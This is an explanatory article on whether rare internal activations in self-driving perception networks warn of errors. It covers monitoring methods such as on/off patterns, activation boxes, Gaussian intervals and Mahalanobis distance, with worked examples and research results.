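# Rare internal activations as a warning of failure in self-driving perception

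## What is an unexpected condition for a driving network?

Self-driving cars use neural networks to interpret data from their cameras and other sensors. Engineers train these networks rather than writing their rules by hand. They feed a network many recorded examples and adjust its internal weights until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The trained network can drive well on roads and in weather like those in the examples. In other conditions, its output may be badly wrong, and the output itself may not show the error.

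One proposed safeguard monitors the network's intermediate calculations. A network computes thousands of numbers between the camera image and the steering command, and engineers can record which combinations of them occur on the training data. A second program in the car can then treat a combination that seldom or never occurred there, called a rare state, as a warning. Three claims about this safeguard need separate evidence: that rare states mark unfamiliar inputs, that they mark errors, and that monitoring them adds anything to monitoring the vehicle's state (such as its speed) and the network's outputs. The first two claims are separate because a rare state could easily mark an unfamiliar input that the network handles well.

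### One image through DAVE-2

NVIDIA's DAVE-2 only keeps a car in its lane, and it is small enough to trace from input to output. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described a nine-layer network that turns the image from one front-facing camera into one steering value, 30 times a second.

The picture enters DAVE-2 as a grid of pixels. The first layer only rescales the pixel values, and training does not change it. The next five layers are convolutional. Each slides a small window across the grid, multiplies the values inside the window by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum to get the output at that position. The weights are the same at every position, so weights that produce large numbers at the edge of a road do so wherever the edge appears in the picture. In the first three convolutional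 layers, the window measures five cells by five and moves two cells at a time, which shrinks the grid. In the last two, it measures three by three.

Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They reduce their input to one number, the inverse of the turning radius. The inverse is used because the radius itself would be infinite on a straight road, whereas its inverse passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right one. Later networks often output a steering angle instead. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) treats a lane-keeping network as a function from an image of, for example, 44,800 pixels to a steering angle between −25° and +25°.

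A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer is a set of units that work at the same stage of the calculation, and an internal state is the combined activations of one or more layers for a given input. DAVE-2 computes a new internal state for every frame and keeps no memory of the previous one. Each steering decision depends only on the current frame, according to a reply in the discussion of NVIDIA's blog post about the system, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*.

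Bojarski and colleagues published images of some of these activations. For an unpaved road, the first two convolutional layers clearly showed the road's outline, although the network had been trained only on the human driver's steering, without labelled road edges. For a forest with no road, the same layers showed mostly noise. The forest image is a small example of what a monitor would look for, an input unlike the training data that produces a visibly different internal state. However, these are only two hand-picked images, and neither was paired with a measured failure.

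Even here, it is not obvious which layer a monitor should read. The convolutional layers are meant to extract features and the fully connected layers to steer, but Bojarski and colleagues warned that training the whole network at once leaves no clear boundary between the two functions.

Current systems do much more than steer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from camera-to-steering networks to designs such as UniAD, which detects and tracks road users, maps the road, predicts motion and plans a path, with every task organised around the plan. LaneSegNet handles the mapping part, taking seven camera views that cover 360 degrees around the car and outputting the lanes. *Optimizing LaneSegNet for Real-Time Lane Topology Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides the network into a feature extractor, a lane encoder, a lane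 decoder and a prediction head. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed system whose encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects, semantics and embeddings (lists of numbers that later parts of the system use).

In networks of this size, researchers choose which part of the calculation to read as the internal state. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied a planner called VAD and read 512 numbers from just before it produces its path. Of these, 256 relate the car to other road users and 256 relate it to the map. The path consists of six future positions, or twelve numbers, which gives a monitor much more to check than DAVE-2's single steering value.

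### Inputs the training data did not contain

The training distribution is the range of inputs the training examples came from and how often each kind occurred. Nominal conditions are the driving conditions the network was trained for. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data contained none of its kind.

Whether a kind of weather is OOD therefore depends on the network's training data. NVIDIA collected its 72 hours of driving in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night, so a snowy evening is an ordinary input for DAVE-2, though it would be OOD for a network trained only on sunny laps. But NVIDIA kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, so even a lane change in good weather is outside DAVE-2's training set.

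*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) sorts unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. Sometimes the object belongs to no category the network has. If the training categories do not include dogs, the network has no correct label to give when a dog crosses the road. Sometimes the content is ordinary, but snow, fog, darkness or a defective sensor has altered the image. And sometimes a familiar object appears in an odd form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures were taken in summer. The distinction matters in practice because a backup sensor or a noise filter may compensate for a degraded image but will not help with an overturned truck.

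Common driving conditions can also combine into a rare situation. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, give the example of moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic with sudden braking. A training set may contain each of these conditions many times but never all of them together. Whether such an input counts as OOD depends on how finely one divides inputs into kinds, and there is no agreed way to do this. Rahmani and colleagues also point out that an unusual object far from the drivable area is an anomaly but need not affect the car's driving.

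Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it catches rather than the unfamiliar inputs it detects, because some OOD inputs are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors. This seems right for a safety device, though it makes testing harder because someone has to establish the correct output.

### The two causes of failure in ISO 21448

Research on driving monitors often cites ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers cars that do something dangerous even though no part has broken and no program has crashed. Faults of those kinds are covered by a separate series, ISO 26262. According to Stocco and colleagues, SOTIF lists two root causes of failure. One is an unknown external condition, meaning a type of road, weather or lighting that nobody knew about when the network was trained.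 The other is internal uncertainty, by which they mean bugs in the model, such as inadequate training data or poorly chosen architecture or training settings.

The standard's own account is somewhat different. ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can technically do, and a triggering condition as a specific circumstance that activates it. In its example, an emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that lead to the mistake. On this account a failure needs both, so snow does not cause one in a network that copes with snow. The difference may partly come from the edition, since Stocco and colleagues cite the 2019 version and ISO reworked the definitions for 2022 to clarify how hazards arise.

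The division into two causes is still useful because an experimenter can change the weather or damage the network independently. It also partly explains the appeal of monitoring internal states, since a monitor that uses only camera images cannot detect a defective network when the images are ordinary.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor as a program that runs alongside a network without modifying it and reads its inputs, internal layers or outputs. The monitor computes a score at each moment and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The car can then slow down or hand control to a human driver. A monitor of rare states uses a novelty score, which rises as the network's internal state becomes less like those seen in training. There are several ways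 to compute this score.

To see how researchers grade a monitor, take 100 driving moments with invented scores between 0 and 1. A failure followed ten of them.

| Monitor's score | Failure followed | No failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 28 |
| Below 0.4 | 1 | 50 |
| All moments | 10 | 90 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the monitor raises 20 alarms, of which 8 precede a failure and 12 are false. Precision is the share of alarms that precede a failure, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of failures that an alarm precedes, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of uneventful moments that set off an alarm, here 12 of 90, or about 13%.

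Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves seven alarms. Precision rises to 71% and the false-positive rate drops to 2%, but half the failures now occur without warning. Stocco and colleagues choose a threshold by fixing the false-positive rate they will tolerate in advance and deriving the threshold from scores on nominal driving, which requires no examples of failure. Advani and colleagues use frames with known errors to choose the threshold for their novelty scores, picking the one where recall minus the false-positive rate is greatest. Of the three thresholds in the table, 0.6 gives the largest difference.

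AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten failures and ninety uneventful moments form 900 pairs. The failure is in a higher row of the table in 724 pairs, and both moments share a row in another 118, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (724 + 59) / 900, or 0.87.

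An alarm with a respectable AUROC of 0.87 can still be useless when failures are rare. Suppose failures occur in one of every 1,000 moments instead of one in ten, while recall and the false-positive rate at the 0.6 threshold stay the same. Every 1,000 moments would then bring about 133 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 true ones, so precision would fall below 1%. The AUROC would still be 0.87 because it does not depend on how common failures are.

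### Frame errors and vehicle failures

All of these measures depend on what counts as a failure, which varies between studies. It can mean a frame error, which is a wrong output on a single image, or a vehicle failure, which is an event on the road such as leaving the lane. ISO similarly distinguishes an "output insufficiency" of one component from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. The component may contribute to that behaviour alone or together with others.

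NVIDIA used both kinds of measure for DAVE-2. In training, the network's error on each image was the squared difference between its steering command and the desired one. In simulation, NVIDIA counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane.

The two can diverge in either direction. At 50 km/h a car covers less than half a metre between two frames, so one bad steering value among good ones hardly moves it. But a car that holds a heading just one degree off the direction of the lane drifts a metre sideways in about four seconds, and none of the steering values over those 120 or so frames need look alarming. Guan and colleagues explain that a network that departs from the expert's driving may also reach positions that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors. NVIDIA tried to prevent this by adding artificially shifted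 and rotated images, each with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds.

Advani and colleagues study frame errors. A LaneSegNet frame fails if the predicted lanes are on average more than 0.5 metres from the true lanes they match. A VAD frame fails if the planned path is on average more than two metres from the path the car took. These limits are partly a matter of choice, and raising LaneSegNet's from 0.3 to 0.75 metres cut the share of failing frames from 80% to 14%. Advani and colleagues also leave out frames in which no predicted lane matches a true one, and some of these may be among LaneSegNet's worst.

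Their data are recordings, so the car follows the route a human drove regardless of what the network outputs. An error on one frame therefore cannot push the car off the road, and the network never has to recover from its own mistakes.

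## Why should a rare internal state signal trouble?

Treating rare states as warnings draws partly on software testing. Code that no test has run may contain an unnoticed bug, so testers try to run all of the code. Liu, Tian and colleagues apply this reasoning to neural networks in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023). They argue that if the training data seldom produced a certain level of activation in a unit, the network is more likely to make an error on an input that produces it.

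The analogy is loose because a network turns any internal state into an output, including states that never occurred in training, and many of those outputs may be correct. Inferring from a rare state that the output is unreliable takes four steps, each of which depends on an assumption that can be false.

### From recurring features to unreliable outputs

During training, some units come to respond to features that recur in the examples and help predict the right output. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the DeepTest tool to find errors in steering networks, say that the early layers of such a network extract edges and the deeper ones identify objects such as stop signs and other cars. They give this as background and did not measure it, though the road outline in DAVE-2's early layers fits the description. The argument for treating rare states as a warning rests on the assumption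 that the features that helped in training are also the ones that matter on the road. A network could instead learn to follow a guard rail that happened to stand beside every training road. Its internal state would then look familiar next to any guard rail, even one that curves away from the lane.

If units respond to recurring features, familiar inputs should produce recurring combinations of activations. This requires enough training data to show the usual combinations, and a definition of "combination" loose enough for them to repeat. A layer of 64 units that are each either on or off has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns, so a monitor that required an exact match might flag many ordinary frames as new. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a related result that even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of the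 training images. Monitors therefore have to accept patterns that are similar to those seen in training. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), for example, stored the patterns from training and raised a warning only if none of them was similar to the new one.

An unfamiliar input should then produce an unusual combination of active units. Steering networks provide some evidence for this. Tian and colleagues altered 1,000 road images in seven ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them, and recorded which units were active. For each pair of alterations, they took the units active under at least one of the two and computed the share active under only one. The median share ranged from 0.67 in one network to 0.002 in a recurrent network, which bases each steering decision on 100 frames rather than one. In most of the networks,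 different alterations activated different units. But Tian and colleagues compared the altered images with each other, not with the training data, so the units may still have formed combinations that were common in training.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that an unfamiliar input does not always produce an unusual internal state. They trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A novelty score based on distance from the training states separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the two produced overlapping internal states.

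A better novelty score would not necessarily help. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on the internal states of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real monitor would not have. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, even with the largest network they tried. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That claim is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate states that a linear one cannot. But the result does suggest that some of the information needed to tell familiar from unfamiliar images is not in the internal state.

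Sometimes an unfamiliar input produces a familiar state for a good reason. Li and colleagues note that designers deliberately build networks to ignore changes that should not affect the answer. A steering network that ignores the colour of the grass verge will enter much the same state whether the grass is green or brown, and it will steer equally well. The monitor raises no alarm and no failure follows. The dogs are the dangerous case because the classifier ignores a difference that should change its answer.

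The last step is that the later layers are less reliable on the unusual combination because training never fitted them to it. Whether this is true depends on the weights. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives activations from two units, with weights of 2 and 0. Activations of 1 and 1 give a weighted sum of 2. Activations of 1 and 9 also give 2, even if the second unit never went above 3 in training. The second state is rare, but this unit's output is the same. A novelty score that treats both units alike would raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues try to allow for this by multiplying each activation by a measure of its influence on the output.

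Even when the change does affect the output, reliability may decline only gradually. Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier called ResNet-34 on brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original test images and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of brightening. This supports the idea that performance worsens as inputs move away from the training data. But if a monitor flagged every image at the first level of brightening, about 80% of the flagged images would be ones the classifier got right.

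None of these steps covers the errors a network makes on familiar inputs. The same ResNet-34 misclassified about 6% of the unaltered test images and 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training sets often contain examples that the network gets wrong. A monitor that uses the whole training set to define normal will treat the internal states behind those errors as normal too. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving those states out slightly raised one monitor's average recall of errors, from 0.75 to 0.77.

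### How a real correlation can give a weak monitor

Even if the network rarely fails on familiar frames, those failures may still make up most of the car's total. Suppose that 2% of frames are unfamiliar, and that the network fails on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Suppose also that a monitor flags 80% of the unfamiliar frames and 5% of the familiar ones, and that within each group its flags are independent of failure. These invented rates give the following average numbers for 10,000 frames.

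| Frames | Total | Failures | Flagged | Flagged failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 40 | 160 | 32 |
| Familiar | 9,800 | 98 | 490 | 4.9 |
| All | 10,000 | 138 | 650 | 36.9 |

Flagged frames fail 5.7% of the time (36.9 of 650), about five times the 1.1% rate for unflagged frames (101.1 of 9,350). With enough data, this link would be highly statistically significant. Yet 94% of the alarms are false, and 73% of the failures occur in unflagged frames.

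The AUROC shows the same gap. This monitor gives only two scores, flagged and unflagged, so its AUROC is easy to calculate from the table. It is 0.88 for telling unfamiliar frames from familiar ones and 0.60 for telling failures from non-failures. A reader who saw only the 0.88 could easily mistake a good detector of unfamiliar frames for a good detector of failures.

Even a perfect novelty score, which would flag all 200 unfamiliar frames and nothing else, would catch only 40 of the 138 failures (29%), because the other 98 occur on familiar frames. Four in five of its alarms would still be false.

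Guérin and colleagues ran the equivalent test on real image classifiers. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels of 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two networks for each. Its recall of errors was highest when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object absent from training, but the median was still below 0.93. Recall was lower when the images were altered versions of familiar ones. These figures are far higher than the 29% in the example, partly because a network always misclassifies a kind of object it has no label for, whereas the network in the example handles 80% of the unfamiliar frames correctly.

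The share of unfamiliar frames matters just as much. If half the frames were unfamiliar and every other rate stayed the same, precision would rise from 5.7% to 19%, and the monitor would catch 76% of failures instead of 27%. A test set with that mix can therefore make a monitor look much more useful than it would be on ordinary roads, although it may be a fair test for a car driving in snow for the first time.

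The most questionable assumption in the example is that flags are independent of failure within each group. Under this assumption, a flag helps predict failure only by helping to identify unfamiliar frames. If the 490 flagged familiar frames instead included 30% of the familiar failures, the monitor would catch 44% of all failures with the same number of alarms. One way to test whether rare states carry this extra information is to compare the internal states behind correct and incorrect outputs on familiar inputs alone.

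### Rare pairs of units in a clothing classifier

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) made this comparison in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*. Their experiment is the most literal test of the argument, since it counts combinations of units that were rarely active together in training. It used pictures of clothing rather than driving scenes.

The units in their networks output either zero or a positive number, so it is natural to call a unit active when its output is above zero. For two units n and m, the co-activation rate is the share of inputs activating n that also activate m:

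rate(n, m) = Σᵢ nᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is 1 if unit n is active on training input i and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the same for unit m. The order of the units matters. If n is active on 1,000 training images, m on 10,000, and both on 100, then rate(n, m) is 10% but rate(m, n) is 1%. A rare co-activation occurs when two units are active together on a new input even though their rate on the training inputs was below a chosen threshold, such as 5%. Myllyaho and colleagues counted both orders, so one pair of units can add two to the total.

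They trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of clothing, each 28 pixels square. They removed one class from each network's training data. Three of the networks were convolutional. Two of these were trained without ankle boots, one with an output for that label and one without, and the third was trained without shirts. The fourth was a much smaller, fully connected network trained without ankle boots. After training, they calculated the co-activation rates on the same training images, then counted the rare co-activations on every test image, including those from the missing class.

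The first network correctly classified 91.8% of the test images from its nine trained classes. Its counts of rare co-activations per image at the 5% threshold were as follows.

| Count per image | Correct (8,265 images) | Incorrect (735 images) | Withheld class (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 3 | 25 | 524 |
| Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| Mean | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Largest | 739,477 | 688,498 | 494,998 |

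A typical correct image produced rare co-activations in less than 0.01% of the network's ordered pairs of units. The counts look enormous because the layer sizes imply more than 10,000 units, and so over 100 million such pairs.

The median for ankle boots was about nine times the median for correct images, while the median for incorrect images was only about one and a half times as high. The mean for incorrect images was just 4% higher than the mean for correct ones. The differences among all three groups were statistically significant, but with thousands of images, a difference can be significant and still be far too small to sort one image from another. The largest count was on an image that the network classified correctly, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging that image would have missed every ankle boot and every error.

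A stricter threshold for rarity did not solve the problem. When Myllyaho and colleagues counted only pairs with a rate below 0.1%, the median fell to zero in all three groups. Removing the spare output also made little difference. The second network's medians were about 4,500 for correct images, 7,200 for incorrect ones and 49,600 for ankle boots.

The network trained without shirts gave a much weaker result. Its medians were 11,702 for correct images, 11,950 for incorrect ones and about 15,500 for shirts. The difference between correct and incorrect images was not statistically significant, and the mean was lower for the incorrect ones. Shirts probably share most of their features with the T-shirts, pullovers and coats that remained in the training set, much as Li and colleagues' dogs resembled cats. With shirts removed, the network got 95.6% of the remaining images right, against 91.8%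 for the same design with ankle boots removed. This supports the explanation because it suggests that shirts were the hardest class to tell from the others.

In the small fully connected network, rare co-activations almost never occurred. With any output above zero counted as active, no image had more than one at the 5% threshold. One occurred on 4.2% of the ankle boots, 2.6% of the incorrect images and 1.6% of the correct ones. These rates are in the expected order, but an alarm based on them would miss 958 of the 1,000 ankle boots. Myllyaho and colleagues suggest that a small network has to use most of its units for every image, which leaves few pairs of units that rarely activate together. If so, the method should suit large networks better, but the evidence is weak because it comes from four networks, only one of them small.

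Rarity tracked unfamiliarity much better than it tracked error. The most likely explanation is that most errors on the trained classes were confusions between familiar things. When the network labels a pullover as a coat, its internal state is probably close to the states that real coats produce. Coats were common in training, so few of the active pairs are rare. The state is normal for the wrong class, which co-activation rates cannot show because they pool all the classes. An ankle boot, by contrast, can combine features that no single training class had together. Myllyaho and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their numbers.

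They offer two other explanations. They calculated the rates on the whole training set, including images the network misclassified, so some combinations that contribute to errors counted as normal. They also gave every rare pair equal weight, although some pairs may have little effect on the output. Both problems might be fixable, for instance by counting only pairs in certain layers. They also mention the small number of errors, especially the 391 in the network without shirts. A larger sample could show more clearly whether a difference exists, but there is no reason to expect it to increase the difference.

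Cheng and colleagues were more optimistic in 2018, reporting that their monitor could mark a significant portion of misclassifications as unsupported by the training data, with few false alarms. According to Myllyaho and colleagues, that monitor keeps a separate record of patterns for each class and reads only the layer just before the output. These differences in method may matter. With separate records, a pullover labelled as a coat would have to resemble the training coats in particular to avoid being flagged. But Myllyaho and colleagues object that the 2018 study did not separate errors on familiar classes from errors on new ones, so it is hard to tell which kind the monitor was catching.

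Myllyaho and colleagues see more promise in averaging the count over many inputs to detect concept drift, a gradual change in the data. In the first network, images from the trained classes averaged about 39,100 rare co-activations. If one in ten incoming images were an ankle boot, the average would rise to about 46,800, and an engineer could notice the rise even though single images vary too much to judge. In a car, the average might reveal that conditions had changed during a drive, but it would not identify the frame on which the car was about to make a mistake.

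No one seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The University of Helsinki's *Lalli Myllyaho defends his PhD thesis On Quality Assurance of Intelligent Systems* (2023), a summary of the thesis that includes this work, claims only that the method has potential to detect drift and new kinds of data, not wrong predictions.

The closest later test is by Liu and colleagues, who score units one at a time instead of in pairs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, their score separated familiar images from those of four other datasets with an average AUROC of 0.95. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average was 0.87, and the AUROC fell to 0.73 when the unfamiliar images were photographs of places. They report better results than 21 earlier methods at detecting unfamiliar images, but that ranking might not carry over to detecting wrong predictions. When Guérin and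 colleagues compared six other monitors in 54 test scenarios, the ranking changed depending on which of the two the monitors had to detect.

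## How is the rarity of an internal state measured?

A monitor for rare states needs a summary of the training states and a rule for comparing new states with that summary. Researchers have tried many summaries, and a state that is ordinary under one can be extremely rare under another, even in a layer with only two units.

Suppose the training data produced four internal states, (1, 1.2), (2, 1.8), (3, 3.2) and (4, 3.8), where the first number is the activation of unit A and the second is the activation of unit B. The two activations never differ by more than 0.2. On the road, the layer enters the state (1.2, 3.6). Each activation is within its training range, but the combination of low A and high B never occurred in training.

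### On/off patterns

The monitor by Cheng and colleagues stores one bit per unit, which is 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. After training, they run the training images through the network again and store the patterns of those it classifies correctly, with a separate set for each class. On the road, the monitor looks up the new pattern in the set for the predicted class. It allows for small differences by using the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between two patterns. If the only stored pattern is 001 and the monitor allows a distance of one, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

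Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compressed decision tree that checks one unit at a time and merges branches that continue identically. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram holds. The weakness is memory use, which depends on the order in which the diagram checks the units. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) notes that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large layers. The 2018 study put the practical limit at about 200 units and suggested monitoring only the most influential units of a larger layer.

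They first tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded the activations of a layer of 40 units just before the output. The network misclassified 1.19% of the test images. The last column below follows from that rate and the other two columns.

| Distance allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
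| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At a distance of two, a flagged image is about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an image picked at random. Cheng and colleagues emphasise this precision, but the monitor misses 84% of the errors at that setting. Every test image belonged to a class the network had trained on, so the result still shows that a rare state can indicate an error on a familiar kind of input. It also answers the objection by Myllyaho and colleagues that the errors might have come from new classes.

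The second test, on German traffic signs, is much weaker evidence. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign, and it read 21 of the layer's 84 units. At a distance of three, it flagged 4.58% of the images, and 54.54% of those were errors. Their percentages for this test all fit a set of 240 images, which would mean six errors among eleven alarms. They also tried the method on a network that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but gave no figures.

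In the two-unit example, every training state has the pattern on/on, and so does (1.2, 3.6). The monitor does not use activation size, so it accepts this state and would also accept (100, 100). Counting rare co-activations would not flag (1.2, 3.6) either, since A and B are always active together.

The threshold need not be zero. If a unit counts as on only above 2.5, the training patterns are off/off and on/on, and the new state's pattern, off/on, is not among them. But the monitor would accept it again if it allowed a Hamming distance of one. Using two bits per unit gives four activation ranges, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, but the Hamming distance then no longer measures how far an activation has moved. Moving from the second range to the third changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one.

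Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a 2023 version by Olber, Radlak and colleagues that stores the patterns as plain arrays instead of in the diagram. It uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them at once. Each lookup takes more computation as the training set grows, but memory use is modest, at about 630 kilobytes for 60,000 patterns of 84 bits.

### Boxes around the training states

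Recording the range of each unit's activation keeps some of the information that on/off patterns lose. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) store the smallest and largest activation of every unit over the correctly classified training images of a class. These limits form a box with one dimension per unit. The monitor raises an alarm if any unit's activation falls outside its range.

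The box in the example runs from 1 to 4 for A and from 1.2 to 3.8 for B. It excludes (100, 100) but contains (1.2, 3.6). A box includes every combination of the values it allows, even if most of those combinations never occurred. A score that is computed one unit at a time, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, has the same weakness.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by sorting the training states of each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. They use k-means, which assigns every state to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. They add clusters until another one brings little improvement. With two clusters, the example has one box from (1, 1.2) to (2, 1.8) and another from (3, 3.2) to (4, 3.8). The new state is outside both, so the monitor now classifies it as rare.

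They also tried shapes they call octagons, which limit the sum and the difference of every pair of units as well as each unit alone. In training, A minus B was always between −0.2 and 0.2. In the new state it is −2.4, so an octagon would catch that state without any clustering. But the number of pairs is a problem, since a layer of 512 units already has 130,816. On MNIST, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took two seconds, detected more new classes and raised fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also considered more complex shapes and settled on boxes, partly because they require less computation.

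A box stores only two numbers per unit, regardless of the number of training images, and checking it takes two comparisons per unit. Henzinger and colleagues checked 10,000 MNIST images in about two seconds on a laptop, using four layers. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 units. With 84 units, it ran out of memory while they were building it, well short of the 200 units that Cheng and colleagues considered practical.

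A box accepts every state it was built from, but it may reject many ordinary new ones. If a class has 1,000 training images, a new image of the same kind has about a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range for any given unit. If 84 units vary independently, about 15% of familiar images would set off an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and enlarged those boxes by 10%. *LoRA-BAM* (2025), which applies boxes to language models, widens each side by a multiple of that dimension's standard deviation, chosen so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Other designs widen the ranges to tolerate small changes to the input.

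### Gaussian intervals for each unit

A single unusual training image can greatly enlarge a box. An alternative is to compute each unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ and accept activations between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), this interval contains about 95% of them, and a few outliers hardly change it.

Some familiar activations must now fall outside their intervals. With 84 independent units, the chance that all of them are inside is 0.95⁸⁴, or about 1%. The monitor therefore counts the units outside and raises an alarm only when the count is unusually high.

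Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, applied this to PolyYOLO, which finds and labels the objects in a street scene. They computed the intervals from 500 training images and set aside 100 other images for calibration. For each new image, the monitor calculates the share of calibration images with at least as many units outside their intervals, such as 0.03 for three of the 100. It raises an alarm if the share is below a chosen threshold. This ties the threshold to a false-alarm rate, but with 100 calibration images the rate can be set only in steps of one percentage point. For a camera taking 30 pictures a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm about every three seconds.

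In the example, the intervals run from 0.26 to 4.74 for A and from 0.41 to 4.59 for B. The monitor accepts (1.2, 3.6) because both values fall within their intervals, as they do with the single box. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) therefore borrows the clustering from the box monitor and calculates separate intervals for each cluster. Whichever cluster (1.2, 3.6) is compared with, one of its two units now falls outside its interval. The state counts as rare if the monitor allows no violations, and as ordinary if it allows one.

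Their test measured how many wrong predictions were caught, including those on familiar images. They set every threshold so that 90% of correctly classified familiar images passed, so flagging images at random at the same rate would catch about 10% of the errors. On CIFAR-10, plain intervals on the last hidden layer caught only 5.2% of the errors on familiar images, which is worse than random. Using intervals in three clusters raised this to 21.7%, but still missed nearly four in five errors. On traffic signs, clustering raised the share caught from 21.7% to 49.9%.

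The 2024 monitor caught slightly fewer of those CIFAR-10 errors, 19.6% instead of 21.7%, when it read only the quarter of units with the most influence on the output.

### Mahalanobis distance

The methods so far detect the odd combination in (1.2, 3.6) only if someone picks a suitable threshold or splits the data into clusters. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the relation between units directly. If z is the new state, μ the mean training state and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair varies together, the squared distance is

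D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The mean of the four training states is (2.5, 2.5). The variance is 1.25 for A and 1.09 for B, and their covariance is 1.15. The new state differs from the mean by −1.3 in A and by 1.1 in B. For two units, the formula becomes

D² = [1.09 × (−1.3)² − 2 × 1.15 × (−1.3) × 1.1 + 1.25 × 1.1²] / (1.25 × 1.09 − 1.15²) = 6.64 / 0.04 ≈ 166

The distance D is therefore about 12.9 for the new state, compared with 1.4 for each training state. In straight-line distance, the new state is 1.7 from the mean and two of the training states are 2.0 from it, so the new state would not stand out.

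*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) explains the large number by writing D² as a sum over independent directions in which the training states vary. Each term is the squared deviation in one direction divided by the variance there, so directions with little variance get the most weight. In the example, A and B rise and fall together. The training states therefore hardly vary in the direction where one rises and the other falls, and almost all of the new state's distance comes from that direction.

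*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made this a standard score for image classifiers. The method calculates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean. The method was tested on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the basic score rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's confidence.

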